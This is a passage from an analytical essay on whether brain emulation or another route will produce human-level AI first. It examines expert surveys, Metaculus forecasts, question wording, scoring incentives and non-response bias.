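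This limit applies to the share who would have marked emulation, not to the probability they gave it. If the 29 TOP100 respondents marked only approaches they thought had at least a one-in-three chance of coming first, all of them could have given emulation a 30% chance. Most of them probably gave it much less, but the form did not measure this.

The reasons for the gap are unclear. The TOP100 group were mostly senior people in technical AI, and many of them may not have considered emulation AI research. Some may not have known the term. A general dislike of taking ideas from the brain is a less likely explanation, since Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on computational neuroscience. However, with only 26 responses from the Greek association and 29 from the TOP100 group, they could have missed a moderate difference.

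### The people who marked "no method"

About 30 responses (17.8%) included "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this means that HLMI is impossible, or at least that no research will help to produce it. Few people can have meant that, judging by the next question, which asked by what years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing and offered a "never" box.

| Probability of HLMI | Clicked "never" | Share of 170 responses |
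|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% |

Only two people thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%. Unless some of the others skipped the question, at least 28 of the 30 who marked "no method" also gave a year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, and at least 23 gave a year for a 50% chance.

Some of them may have read "no method" as "no single method". David Weinbaum, for example, commented that no single discipline or approach would achieve HLMI, though the published comments do not show which boxes he marked. Others may have used the option to express doubt, for lack of a better one. Tom Ziemke complained that the question needed an answer such as "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved", and perhaps a stronger one for people convinced it never would be. The number who marked "no method" is close to the 28 who thought that HLMI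 would never be 90% likely, which would make sense if many of them were such doubters. But the published tables do not link the two questions, so the two groups may have been largely different people.

How to treat these 30 responses also affects the figure for emulation. Question 1 did not tell respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, unlike the survey's later questions about the consequences of HLMI. If the 30 people marked nothing else, leaving them out raises the share of every approach. Emulation would rise from 29% to about 35% (49 out of 139), artificial neural networks from 40% to 48%, and cognitive science from 48% to 58%. If some of the 30 also marked other options, which the form's checkboxes may have allowed, the correction would be smaller.

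## Forecasts of the probability that emulation comes first

Participants in two workshops discussed the order of the routes in 2009 and 2011. Since 2016, Metaculus has collected forecasts of the probability that emulation will come first, which votes for the most likely route and marks beside promising approaches don't provide.

### The workshops of 2009 and 2011

The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) held small workshops alongside its annual Singularity Summit. After the 2009 summit, Sandberg reported no useful consensus on which route would come first. The participants agreed much more about which order would be safer. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, describes an informal poll in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way into AGI. One of her reasons is that psychologists already know a good deal about human minds, which would help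 in choosing whom to emulate. However, the poll was about safety, so it doesn't show how likely respondents thought emulation was to come first.

The report from the two-day workshop after the 2011 summit described the exercise as an expert elicitation with many shortcomings. The group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. The report also gave a roughly 14% chance that things would go well if de novo AI came first. This figure assumes that de novo AI comes first and does not estimate how likely that is.

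The report argued that neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation. People sometimes attribute an 85% probability for this to the workshop, but that figure is unconfirmed, as are the number of people behind it and any condition attached to it. If the estimate was unconditional, emulation had at most a 15% chance of coming first, because it would have to come before both neuromorphic AI and de novo AI. If the participants were assuming a large push for emulation, the 15% limit applies only if that push happens.

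Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He gave the usual reason, which is that an emulation needs a working model of every important part of the brain. Researchers will probably be able to simulate the simpler parts first, and other engineers can then use those models in their own designs.

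One objection is that a good model of a neuron isn't enough to show how to build a mind, just as a good transistor isn't. The usual reply is that evolution has already arranged neurons into a system that thinks, so engineers have an example to copy. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the brain they would have to understand. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more knowledge of its details. If the concepts turn out to be harder to learn than the details, emulation could still come first.

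### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus question 372, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, opened on 6 November 2016. An older copy of the page, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, contains the full wording and mentions Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a society in which emulations arrive before other forms of human-level AI.

The question resolves Yes if someone creates a viable emulated human before another form of human-level digital intelligence exists. "Viable" means functioning, lasting and sane, among other things. The emulation must directly simulate the connectome (the map of connections between neurons) and as much of the underlying physical detail as necessary. The other form of intelligence must be a digital entity that can equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities".

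Brain-inspired AI therefore counts as an alternative to emulation, as does de novo AI. A 1% forecast for Yes leaves a combined 99% for these two routes and doesn't show how forecasters would divide it between them. The 2011 Oxford form instead gave respondents a three-way choice.

The averaged cortex, a simulation built from many donors' connectomes, is a hard case here too. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The Metaculus question requires an "emulated human" but does not say that the emulation must copy a particular person, so a sane, lasting averaged cortex might well resolve the question as Yes. If it did not count as an emulated human, it would probably count as the rival to emulation, and the question would resolve as No.

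Metaculus also sets different requirements for the two routes. An emulation has to be sane and to last, but there is no minimum speed, so one that took a month to think through an hour's conversation could arguably qualify. The rival system doesn't have to be sane or last. It needs only the "core" cognitive capabilities, though the page doesn't list which ones those are.

### The edit of 2018

If nobody demonstrates either an emulation or a rival before 1 January 2060, the question will resolve as ambiguous. Under the rules in place until 20 October 2018, it would have resolved No. The change made the forecast conditional on one of the two being demonstrated before 2060.

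Let e be the probability that emulation comes first and does so before 2060, r the probability that a rival comes first and does so before 2060, and n the probability that neither arrives in time. These three add up to 1. Under the old rule a forecaster should have answered e. Under the new rule the outcome n produces neither a Yes nor a No, so the right answer is

e / (e + r) = e / (1 − n)

Suppose someone put emulation at 1%, a rival at 59% and neither at 40%. After the edit, their forecast for emulation should have risen to 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%, even without new evidence. If they had put neither at 10%, it should have risen only to about 1.1%. The edit therefore should have raised forecasts most among people who doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2060.

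Anyone who forecast before the edit and never returned was answering the old question.

The forecast also excludes cases in which neither technology arrives by the question's deadline. Anna, in the earlier example, expects emulation in 2060 and de novo AI in 2090. If she is right, emulation will come first by thirty years, but the question will still resolve as ambiguous. Metaculus is therefore asking her for the probability that emulation comes first in the less likely futures where at least one of the two arrives earlier than she expects. Even someone who firmly believes emulation will come first might give a modest figure for that.

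### The readings

A December 2024 copy of the Metaculus page shows a community prediction of 1.5% that emulation will come first, with a range of 1% to 3%, from 429 forecasters. By October 2025 the prediction was 1.3%, from 434 forecasters. An unconfirmed reading for October 2024 is 2%.

These figures are too close together to be good evidence of a fall. If the 2% was rounded to a whole number, the unrounded figure could have been 1.5%, the same as in December. A few people adjusting their answers could have caused the later drop of 0.2 points, during which the total number of forecasters grew by five. All three figures also come from the question's eighth and ninth years, so they are not evidence of opinion in 2016 or of how forecasters responded to the edit.

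The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and the range beside it covers the middle half of them. This leaves out what the most optimistic forecasters think. With quartiles of 1% and 3% and a median of 1.5%, and ignoring the weights, the average forecast could be as low as

(0 + 1 + 1.5 + 3) / 4 ≈ 1.4%

or as high as

(1 + 1.5 + 3 + 100) / 4 ≈ 26.4%

The upper limit would require a quarter of the forecasters to be certain of emulation, which is very implausible. But if the top quarter averaged 10% and the other three averaged 0.8%, 1.2% and 2%, the overall average would be 3.5%, more than twice the median. So "about 1%" fairly describes the typical forecaster on the site but may understate the average forecast.

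### Do the date forecasts agree?

Metaculus also forecasts when each kind of machine will arrive. The median date for human brain emulation is about 2073. The median for the first general AI system was October 2032 in the July 2026 list of questions. Given this gap of about forty years, a low probability that emulation comes first is unsurprising, though how low also depends on the spread of each forecast.

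Here is one way to work out the probability, assuming for now that the two dates are independent.

1. Counting from October 2026, the medians are about 46 years away for emulation and 6 years away for general AI.
2. Suppose that the logarithm of each waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The middle half of the forecast for emulation then runs from 2054 to 2106, and for general AI from 2030 to 2037.
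3. The difference between the two logarithms also follows a bell curve. Its mean is ln(46/6) = 2.04, and its standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13.
4. Emulation comes first if the difference is below zero. Zero is 2.04/1.13 = 1.80 standard deviations below the mean, and a bell curve has 3.6% of its area beyond that point.

The standard deviation of 0.8 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

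| Standard deviation | Middle half for emulation | Middle half for general AI | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2056 to 2098 | 2031 to 2036 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 2054 to 2106 | 2030 to 2037 | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 2050 to 2117 | 2030 to 2039 | 7.5% |

Counting only cases in which one of them arrives before 2060, as question 372 does, lowers these results by at most about half a point.

The probability that emulation comes first also depends on the shape of the curves, and the same two medians are compatible with values from about 1% to more than 10%. If each machine's chance of arriving were the same every year, the probability would be 6/(46 + 6), or 11.5%, but emulation would then have an almost 9% chance of arriving within the next six years, which hardly anyone with a median of 2073 would accept. The community prediction of 1.3% is consistent with the date forecasts, though it implies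 fairly narrow spreads if the dates are independent.

The arrival times of the three routes probably aren't independent. Eth finds a lot of overlap in the technologies behind them. All three need computing hardware. AI research is one of the two main requirements for de novo AI, and it also speeds up neuroscience, on which both neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI and emulation depend. Eth thinks emulation will probably need tiny probes that can record from inside a living brain, and these would also help the designers of neuromorphic AI. So if emulation arrives unusually early, the other routes will tend to be early too.

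In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two logarithms reduces the standard deviation of their difference from 1.13 to 0.8. Zero is then 2.55 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that emulation comes first drops from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

In the earlier case, where advanced AI helps finish an emulation, emulation depends on AI in a different way. One task the AI could take over is correcting the errors of automatic tracing software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on this task in a dataset covering one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take them roughly 300 billion hours. Advanced AI would probably remove this bottleneck, leaving physical scanning as the main limit. Chemically preparing the tissue would still take at least several weeks.

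Someone who accepts this argument could give emulation a 20% chance of existing by 2050 but almost no chance of coming first, because nearly all of that 20% would come from scenarios where a human-level AI had already done the tracing. Treating the arrival dates of emulation and human-level AI as independent would wrongly count some of those scenarios as ones where emulation came first. The argument is weaker if software well below human level can finish the tracing, and such software has been improving rapidly.

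The arrival dates of the two technologies could also be negatively correlated. If progress in machine learning stalled, some of its money and researchers might move to emulation and speed it up. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the probability from 3.6% to about 7%. A negative correlation seems less likely than a positive one, though, because a stall would also deprive emulation of better tracing software.

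A better calculation would simulate the routes together. Sandberg built a simple Monte Carlo model of when emulation might emerge, which runs many times with different randomly drawn assumptions. He presented it as a first tool for thinking about the problem that might give a rough idea of how close the technology is and how fast it could mature. Estimating which route comes first would require each run to also generate a date for the rival route, using the same hardware assumptions and accounting for how one kind of machine could be used to develop the other.

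### What a forecaster gains by being accurate

There is a practical reason for not reading much into the difference between 1% and 3%. A common way to score forecasts is the logarithmic score, which depends only on q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scaled so that a forecast of 50% earns nothing and a correct certainty earns 100, it is

100 × (1 + log₂ q)

| Forecast for emulation | Score if the answer is No | Score if the answer is Yes |
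|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6 | −564 |
| 3% | 95.6 | −406 |
| 10% | 84.8 | −232 |

A forecaster who said 1% scores about three points more than one who said 3% if the answer is No, but about 158 points less if it is Yes. The score is "proper", meaning that people do best on average by giving the probability they really believe, but the penalty for being slightly off is too small to lead many people to spend an afternoon reading about brain scanning. Someone who believes 3% and enters 1% loses about 1.9 points on average, and someone who believes 1% and enters 3% loses about 1.3.

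The result also won't show who was right. A forecaster who gives emulation a 1% chance of coming first gives a 99% chance that it doesn't, and one who gives it 3% gives a 97% chance that it doesn't, so that outcome is only about 1.02 times as likely on the first view as on the second. There is only one first human-level AI, and it would take the results of many similar questions to tell the two views apart.

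The timetable weakens the incentive further. According to the older copy of the page, Metaculus averages a forecaster's points over the lifetime of the question and advises people to predict early. If the question stays open until 2060, that lifetime is about 43 years. A forecaster who left an outdated 3% in place for one year, when the right figure was 1%, would then lose about 3/43 of a point, or 0.07, and would find out in 2060. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s, the question will quite likely resolve earlier, which would shorten the wait and make each year count for more.

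A spot score uses only the forecast that stands at a single moment. For this question, Metaculus set that moment at 8 November 2016, two days after the question opened, so later forecasts don't affect the score.

Old forecasts create a related problem. The total of 434 includes everyone who has taken part since 2016, and it doesn't show how many have looked at the question again since it was edited or since language models became widely used. The extra weight on recent forecasts helps only if enough people keep making them. Newcomers also see the community's forecast next to the control for entering their own, and copying it is sensible because they have so little to gain from an independent estimate. The agreement among forecasters may therefore exaggerate how many of them considered the question independently.

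### If human-level AI has arguably arrived

A rival to emulation only has to match "most or all" core human cognitive capabilities, and AI could match most of them years before it matches all. Someone who reads the phrase as "most" could argue that language models already qualify and that the question should resolve No, while someone who reads it as "all" could keep the question open by pointing to whatever people still do better, such as learning a new job over months. "Successfully demonstrated" is also open to interpretation, since Metaculus names no test or judge.

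This affects the meaning of the forecast today, well before any resolution. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that Metaculus will apply the lenient reading and resolve the question No on the strength of a system that exists now or will exist very soon. If Metaculus applies the strict reading instead, the forecaster gives emulation a 5% chance of coming first. The right forecast is then

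0.3 × 5% = 1.5%

A forecaster could reach the December 2024 community prediction of 1.5% by giving emulation a 5% chance of arriving before a machine that most people would call fully human-level, while expecting that Metaculus may accept a weaker machine. Another forecaster, sure that Metaculus will be strict, could reach the same figure by giving emulation much worse odds. A small decline in the published figure could therefore mean that forecasters think emulation is less likely to come first or that they expect a lenient decision.

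A late decision would also make the resolution hard to date. Metaculus might conclude in 2031, for example, that a system released in 2026 had met the definition. If it dated the resolution to 2026, five years of forecasts would go unscored, because the older page says that forecasts made after a question has resolved neither gain nor lose points. If it dated the resolution to 2031, it might already have resolved the question Yes for an emulation completed in 2029, because nobody had yet recognised the 2026 system as human-level.

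## How later surveys ask about machine learning

None of the surveys from 2009 to 2013 had an option that described a language model, though disputes about whether human-level AI has already arrived will probably be about language models. Most later surveys of AI researchers have no question about the route. The few questions that come close are about whether today's machine learning will be enough to produce human-level AI.

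### Where language models fit

A large language model is an artificial neural network. During training, a program runs a vast amount of text through the network and adjusts the strength of the connections until the network is good at predicting what comes next.

Building a language model takes three things that were separate options in the 2012–2013 survey: artificial neural networks, large-scale datasets and faster computing hardware. Between 35% and 40% of respondents marked each of these. The published totals don't show how many marked all three, which could be anywhere from none to all 60 people who marked datasets. A respondent who correctly foresaw language models would have marked the same boxes as someone who expected each of the three to help with a different machine. The AGI-09 list has a similar problem because it treated neural networks and probability theory as separate paradigms,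 while language models are neural networks that calculate how probable each possible next word is.

The 2011 form is harder to apply to language models. One could argue for its middle option, "substantially inspired by biology", because the inventors of neural networks started from a simplified nerve cell. Such a cell adds up the signals it receives, passes on a signal of its own, and learns by changing the strength of its connections. Language models still work in roughly this way. Their abilities are spread over billions of connections, which is more like a brain than a list of hand-written rules.

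The argument for "completely artificial" is that engineers have since kept whatever improved the predictions, whether or not a brain does anything similar. No part of a language model comes from a brain scan. The usual training method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and then corrects them all, which a brain probably can't do in the same way. The resulting models also lack some things that brains have. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) concluded that current systems cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory for events that people have.

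"Completely artificial" is the better answer on that form, because the question was how similar the machine would be to a human brain, and a biological origin doesn't make it similar. De novo AI is also the best fit for language models among the three routes.

People who give more weight to the history of neural networks will classify language models differently. But a language model doesn't copy a particular brain, so reclassifying it would only move votes between the two options that got 12 votes each in 2011, and emulation would still have eight.

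### The large surveys of machine-learning researchers

The largest series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts sends to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and similar venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the series' topics as the arrival date of human-level AI, the likely speed of progress and the possible benefits and harms, but does not list the technical route.

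The outline of the 2016 questionnaire in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also mentions no question about the route. It lists questions about the date of HLMI, a possible "intelligence explosion", 32 narrower milestones, AI safety research and why researchers disagree. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

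The closest questions are about how much different inputs, such as better hardware, affect the rate of AI research. A respondent who thought hardware was crucial could still expect any of the three routes to come first, since all three depend on it.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey with 164 complete responses from people at three conferences. One of these, in Prague, brought together the annual AGI conference, a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures and a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, so its participants probably disagreed about which route would produce human-level AI first. But none of the survey's eight main questions asked about this. Six were about how many human tasks AI could do and when, and two were about computing power.

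The definitions in these surveys don't specify a method. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, human-level machine intelligence exists when machines can do "every or almost every task" that people can currently do. The 2023 definition, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concerns feasibility rather than adoption.

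A brain emulation could meet this definition, but the first one might not. Suppose engineers emulate an accountant, and the emulation does the job equally well at ten times the cost. Emulations like this could count as human-level under the 2011 definition once they could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, but under the 2023 definition they would also have to be better and cheaper than the people they replaced. A language model could meet the 2023 definition before they did, even though emulation had matched human abilities first. Respondents may also disagree about whether an emulated person is an "unaided machine".

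The dates in these surveys reveal little about which route respondents expected. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and language models are a plausible reason for the change. Most respondents probably had machine learning in mind, since that was their field. But the questionnaire had no item that would distinguish someone who expected brain emulation to produce HLMI in 2047 from someone who expected a language model to do so that year.

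### The AAAI question about scaling

AAAI did ask about a method, in a survey for a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and ran the survey to add the views of the wider AAAI community. Of the 475 people who answered, about 20% were students, 67% gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, according to AAAI (2025).

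One question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence. Scaling up means using more computing power, more data and larger models, without a fundamentally new method. The Decoder reports that 76% considered success "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and Fortune (2025) puts the share at over three quarters.

The 76% probably doesn't refer to all 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% of them, or about 261 people, chose the questions on reasoning. Other chapters of the report print percentages to two decimal places, which makes it possible to work out how many people answered:

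- In the chapter on AI agents, 29.34%, 68.86%, 54.49% and 41.32% fit 49, 115, 91 and 69 people out of 167.
- In the chapter on ethics and safety, 58.75%, 49.38%, 71.88% and 76.25% fit 94, 79, 115 and 122 people out of 160.

Only about a third of the respondents seem to have answered the questions on each of those topics. If between 160 and 261 people answered the question about scaling, 76% would be 122 to 198 people, or 26% to 42% of the whole sample. With 160 answers, the 95% Wilson interval around 76% would be about 69% to 82%, so sampling error alone would not overturn the majority. A bigger uncertainty is whether people who chose to answer questions about general AI were more or less sceptical than those who skipped them.

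News reports also described the question in different ways. The Decoder's headline is about language models, while Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as whether neural networks alone will be enough. A researcher who thinks general AI needs a new kind of neural network would say that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to work but that neural networks are enough.

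Wording has made a large difference to survey results in this field before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the 2016 survey asked what was meant to be logically the same question in two ways. The median time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years, but the median time until AI would outperform people at all jobs was 120 years.

The word "current" also changes meaning over time. When the survey took place, models trained to reason at length before answering were new. If AAAI asked the same question today, "current approaches" would include any methods added since, so the result could differ even if no one had changed their mind.

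### What the doubters expect instead

People who doubt that scaling will work may favor very different alternatives. Many AAAI respondents thought that symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules and logic, would be needed. Asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques required for human-level reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered chose at least 50%, including 24.8% who chose at least 75%. The other 38.2% chose 25% or less.

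It isn't clear whether half a system means half of its code, its computing time or its importance. Still, the answers point away from emulation. Writing rules of logic doesn't require scanning a brain, so a system that combines a neural network with symbolic AI is normally de novo AI. A respondent who switched from favoring scaling to favoring such a hybrid would have moved from one version of de novo AI to another.

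Other answers in the survey favoured new kinds of neural network. When AAAI asked how to make AI more factual, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures important or very important, more than for any other approach. For trustworthiness, 77% did. These answers show that dissatisfaction with existing networks often goes with hope for better ones, though the questions weren't about general AI. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) lists 17 topics, none of which mentions emulation. The closest is "AI & Cognitive Science".

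Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects scaling without supporting either emulation or symbolic AI. Fortune quotes him as saying that "just scaling up LLMs" will not produce human-level AI, and Scientific American reports that he considers neurosymbolic approaches, which combine neural networks with symbolic AI, "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, also thinks adding a symbolic element is probably a mistake, because methods based on large amounts of data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems into which people built their own knowledge.

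It can be hard to tell whether a system is a hybrid. Scientific American counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic, and describes a method in which a language model translates a problem into Python, runs the code and translates the answer back into ordinary language. If the first human-level AI were a very large language model that constantly wrote and ran programs, some people would call it a success for scaling and others a success for symbolic AI.

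### Forecasts about deep learning

Metaculus also has a related question, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and it includes language models. In a copy of the page from about October 2024, the community prediction from 267 forecasters was 95%.

The average was lower, at 84.8%. Ignoring the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts, one can work out roughly what the less confident half believed. The upper half must average between 95% and 100%, so the lower half averages between

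2 × 84.8% − 100% = 69.6%

and

2 × 84.8% − 95% = 74.6%

The less confident half therefore gave something other than deep learning a 25% to 30% chance on average. A second copy of Barnett's page has an average of 85.1%, which barely changes this estimate.

The forecast also limits the chances of emulation. If c is the probability that deep learning produces the first general AI, and e is the probability that emulation does, then

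e ≤ 1 − c

A forecaster who gave the median answer of 95% can give emulation at most 5%. This assumes that an emulation would not count as "based on deep learning". That is the natural reading, but someone might argue otherwise if researchers had used neural networks to trace the neurons and estimate how each one behaves.

Expert panels have so far added little on this subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes expert surveys as a way to get probabilities or dates for milestones. One survey it covers is run monthly by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists that survey's subjects as AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects, all of which an expert can forecast without naming a method.

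### Two questions that divide the possibilities differently

The questions "emulation or something else?" and "current machine learning or something new?" group the possible outcomes differently, although they sound similar. The table shows where each outcome belongs under each question, with an imaginary researcher's probabilities.

| First human-level AI | Emulation or something else? | Current or new? | Researcher's probability |
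|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up version of current systems | Something else | Current | 25% |
| Neural network with a major new idea | Something else | New | 40% |
| Neural network combined with symbolic AI | Something else | New, or arguably current | 30% |
| Brain-inspired AI without deep learning | Something else | New | 4% |
| Emulation | Emulation | New | 1% |

This researcher gives scaled-up current systems only a 25% chance of coming first, so they would probably join the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted scaling. However, the AAAI question, as reported, was about whether scaling would work at all, and someone could think it would work but that another method would get there sooner. On Barnett's question, they would answer 95% if a hybrid counts as based on deep learning, and 65% if it doesn't. On Metaculus question 372, about emulation, they would answer about 1%. One person can therefore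 strongly doubt scaling, be very confident in deep learning and have almost no confidence in emulation.

The researcher's probabilities also show how much emulation would gain if machine learning disappointed. Suppose it became clear that scaled-up versions of current systems would not come first. If the researcher then shared out that 25% in proportion to the other probabilities, emulation would rise from 1% to only

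1% / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.3%

If deep learning failed in every form, including hybrids, emulation would rise to

1% / (1 − 0.95) = 20%

The second result is probably too high, because emulation would also lose its tracing software. This researcher would consider emulation a serious contender only if new evidence counted against neural networks in general. The AAAI question was only about scaling up the approaches that existed at the time.

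## Who answered and whom they represent

Each percentage reported so far describes the people who answered the question. Whether it also describes AI researchers, or experts in general, depends on how the organisers found respondents and how many of the people they contacted didn't reply.

### Lists, volunteers and missing replies

Müller and Bostrom's target population, the group whose opinion they wanted to know, was "the best experts". No register of such experts exists, so they needed an invitation list as a substitute. They drew up the TOP100 list in May 2013 from citation counts in Microsoft Academic Search. The counts covered all years, which favoured long careers, so a young researcher with the most promising new method would probably not have been on the list.

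Self-selection occurs when people decide whether to join the group that receives the questions. People go to a conference on AGI because the subject interests them, and AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 participants "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about when human-level AI will arrive. Non-response occurs when people receive the questions and don't answer. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of the more than 200 people registered for the AGI-11 conference replied to a survey about timing and benefits emailed afterward. The two problems can reinforce each other, because the keenest participants are also the most likely to fill in a form.

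| Survey or group | How people received the questions | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | Paper form, not anonymous | Not published | 21 | Unknown |
| Oxford poll, 2011 | Anonymous paper form | About 85 (derived) | 35 | About 41% |
| Philosophy conference, 2012 | Email, a year after the event | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI group, 2012 | Announcement at the meeting, then email | 111 | 72 | 65% |
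| Greek association, 2013 | Members' mailing list | About 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 group, 2013 | Personal email | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Metaculus question 372 | Open to anyone | No list | 434 by October 2025 | Not defined |

In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, response rates were highest among people who knew them. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the AGI group's two conferences and hosted the other. The philosophy and AGI groups made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of the responses.

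The AGI group alone made up 20% of those invited. If it had also made up 20% of the responses, emulation would have received about 22% instead of 29%, based on the earlier reweighting.

The hosts' interests may have mattered too. Bostrom co-wrote the 2008 roadmap on emulation, and his institute ran the 2011 conference. People at these meetings were unusually likely to have heard a serious case for emulation. That could have made them better informed than other researchers or just more favourable to emulation, and the results fit either explanation.

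Some people may also have answered more than one survey. Müller and Bostrom mention a "significant overlap" between AGI-09 and the group that Sandberg and Bostrom polled in 2011, but give no number. If ten people had answered both, the two surveys would represent 46 people instead of 56, and some of the agreement between them would come from the same people answering twice. The 2011 forms were anonymous, so they can't be matched with the AGI-09 forms to see who changed their mind.

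### Which fields were missing

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for their main academic discipline:

| Discipline | Responses |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 107 |
| Philosophy | 20 |
| Psychology or cognitive science | 14 |
| Mathematics or physics | 10 |
| Engineering other than computer science | 6 |
| Biology, physiology or neuroscience | 3 |
| Another academic discipline | 9 |
| None | 1 |

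At most three of the roughly 49 respondents who marked emulation worked in the fields that would have to scan a brain and work out what its parts do. But many respondents marked disciplines other than their own. Of the about 81 who marked cognitive science, at least 67 worked mainly in another field.

Neuroscientists are well placed to judge when brain emulation might arrive. They know how fast laboratories can image and trace brain tissue, and they have the best-informed opinions on how much biological detail a model needs. But to say whether emulation will come first, they must also estimate when engineered AI will reach human level, and they may know no more about that than the general public.

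AI researchers can judge progress in machine learning, but most have never had to estimate how long it takes to correct the tracing of a neuron. They may also be biased. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect optimism from people who work on general AI. Optimists are more likely to choose such work, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. The page also notes that these researchers probably have the most relevant expertise. Excluding them to avoid the bias would therefore lose much of that expertise.

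Few neuroscientists are trying to build a brain emulation, so they would not necessarily be biased towards that route. They could be more sceptical of it than computer scientists are, because they know its difficulties well.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) draw a distinction that bears on what each field can be expected to know. They separate "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", which depends on new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. For instance, project managers often estimate a project's length accurately if they are not directly involved in it. The timing of insights is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala think predictions about emulation are among the few that make a convincing case that only grind is needed.

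If they are right, engineers who build brain-imaging equipment but don't work on emulation might predict quite well when emulation will arrive. De novo AI may still depend on ideas nobody has had, in which case no profession can predict its arrival well. Good information about one route is useful, but it doesn't settle which route will come first.

Trained forecasters have less of a stake in either field and more practice in turning mixed evidence into probabilities. But they depend on specialists for the facts, so a forecaster who has read much more about language models than about microscopes may overlook the same things AI researchers do.

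### The people who did not reply

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the survey, so their letter to the TOP100 group asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The letter also said that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence*, which may have discouraged those same people from replying.

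Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 philosophy conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

It is unclear how these refusals affected the figure for emulation. Someone who believes all work in AI has failed might have marked "no method". The same person, asked to assume that HLMI will exist anyway, might have chosen emulation because copying a brain depends least on the methods that failed.

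To learn more about the non-respondents, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three answered. The one from the conference expected HLMI later than the conference group's median, while the two from the TOP100 group expected it earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

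The check compared only the dates, so it gives no information about the route. Three answers would have given little information about it anyway. If all three people had left emulation unmarked, the formula used earlier for the TOP100 group would still put the upper limit on the share of non-respondents who would mark it at 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

### How far non-response could move the 2011 result

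The 2011 poll shows how much missing replies could affect the results. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms and estimated a response rate of about 41%, which implies 85 or 86 potential respondents. The calculation below assumes 85.

1. Eight people chose emulation, and 24 chose one of the other options.
2. The other 53 people's choices are unknown: 50 returned no form and three skipped the question.
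3. If none of the 53 would have chosen emulation, its share of the whole group is 8/85, or 9.4%.
4. If all of them would have, its share is (8 + 53)/85, or 71.8%.

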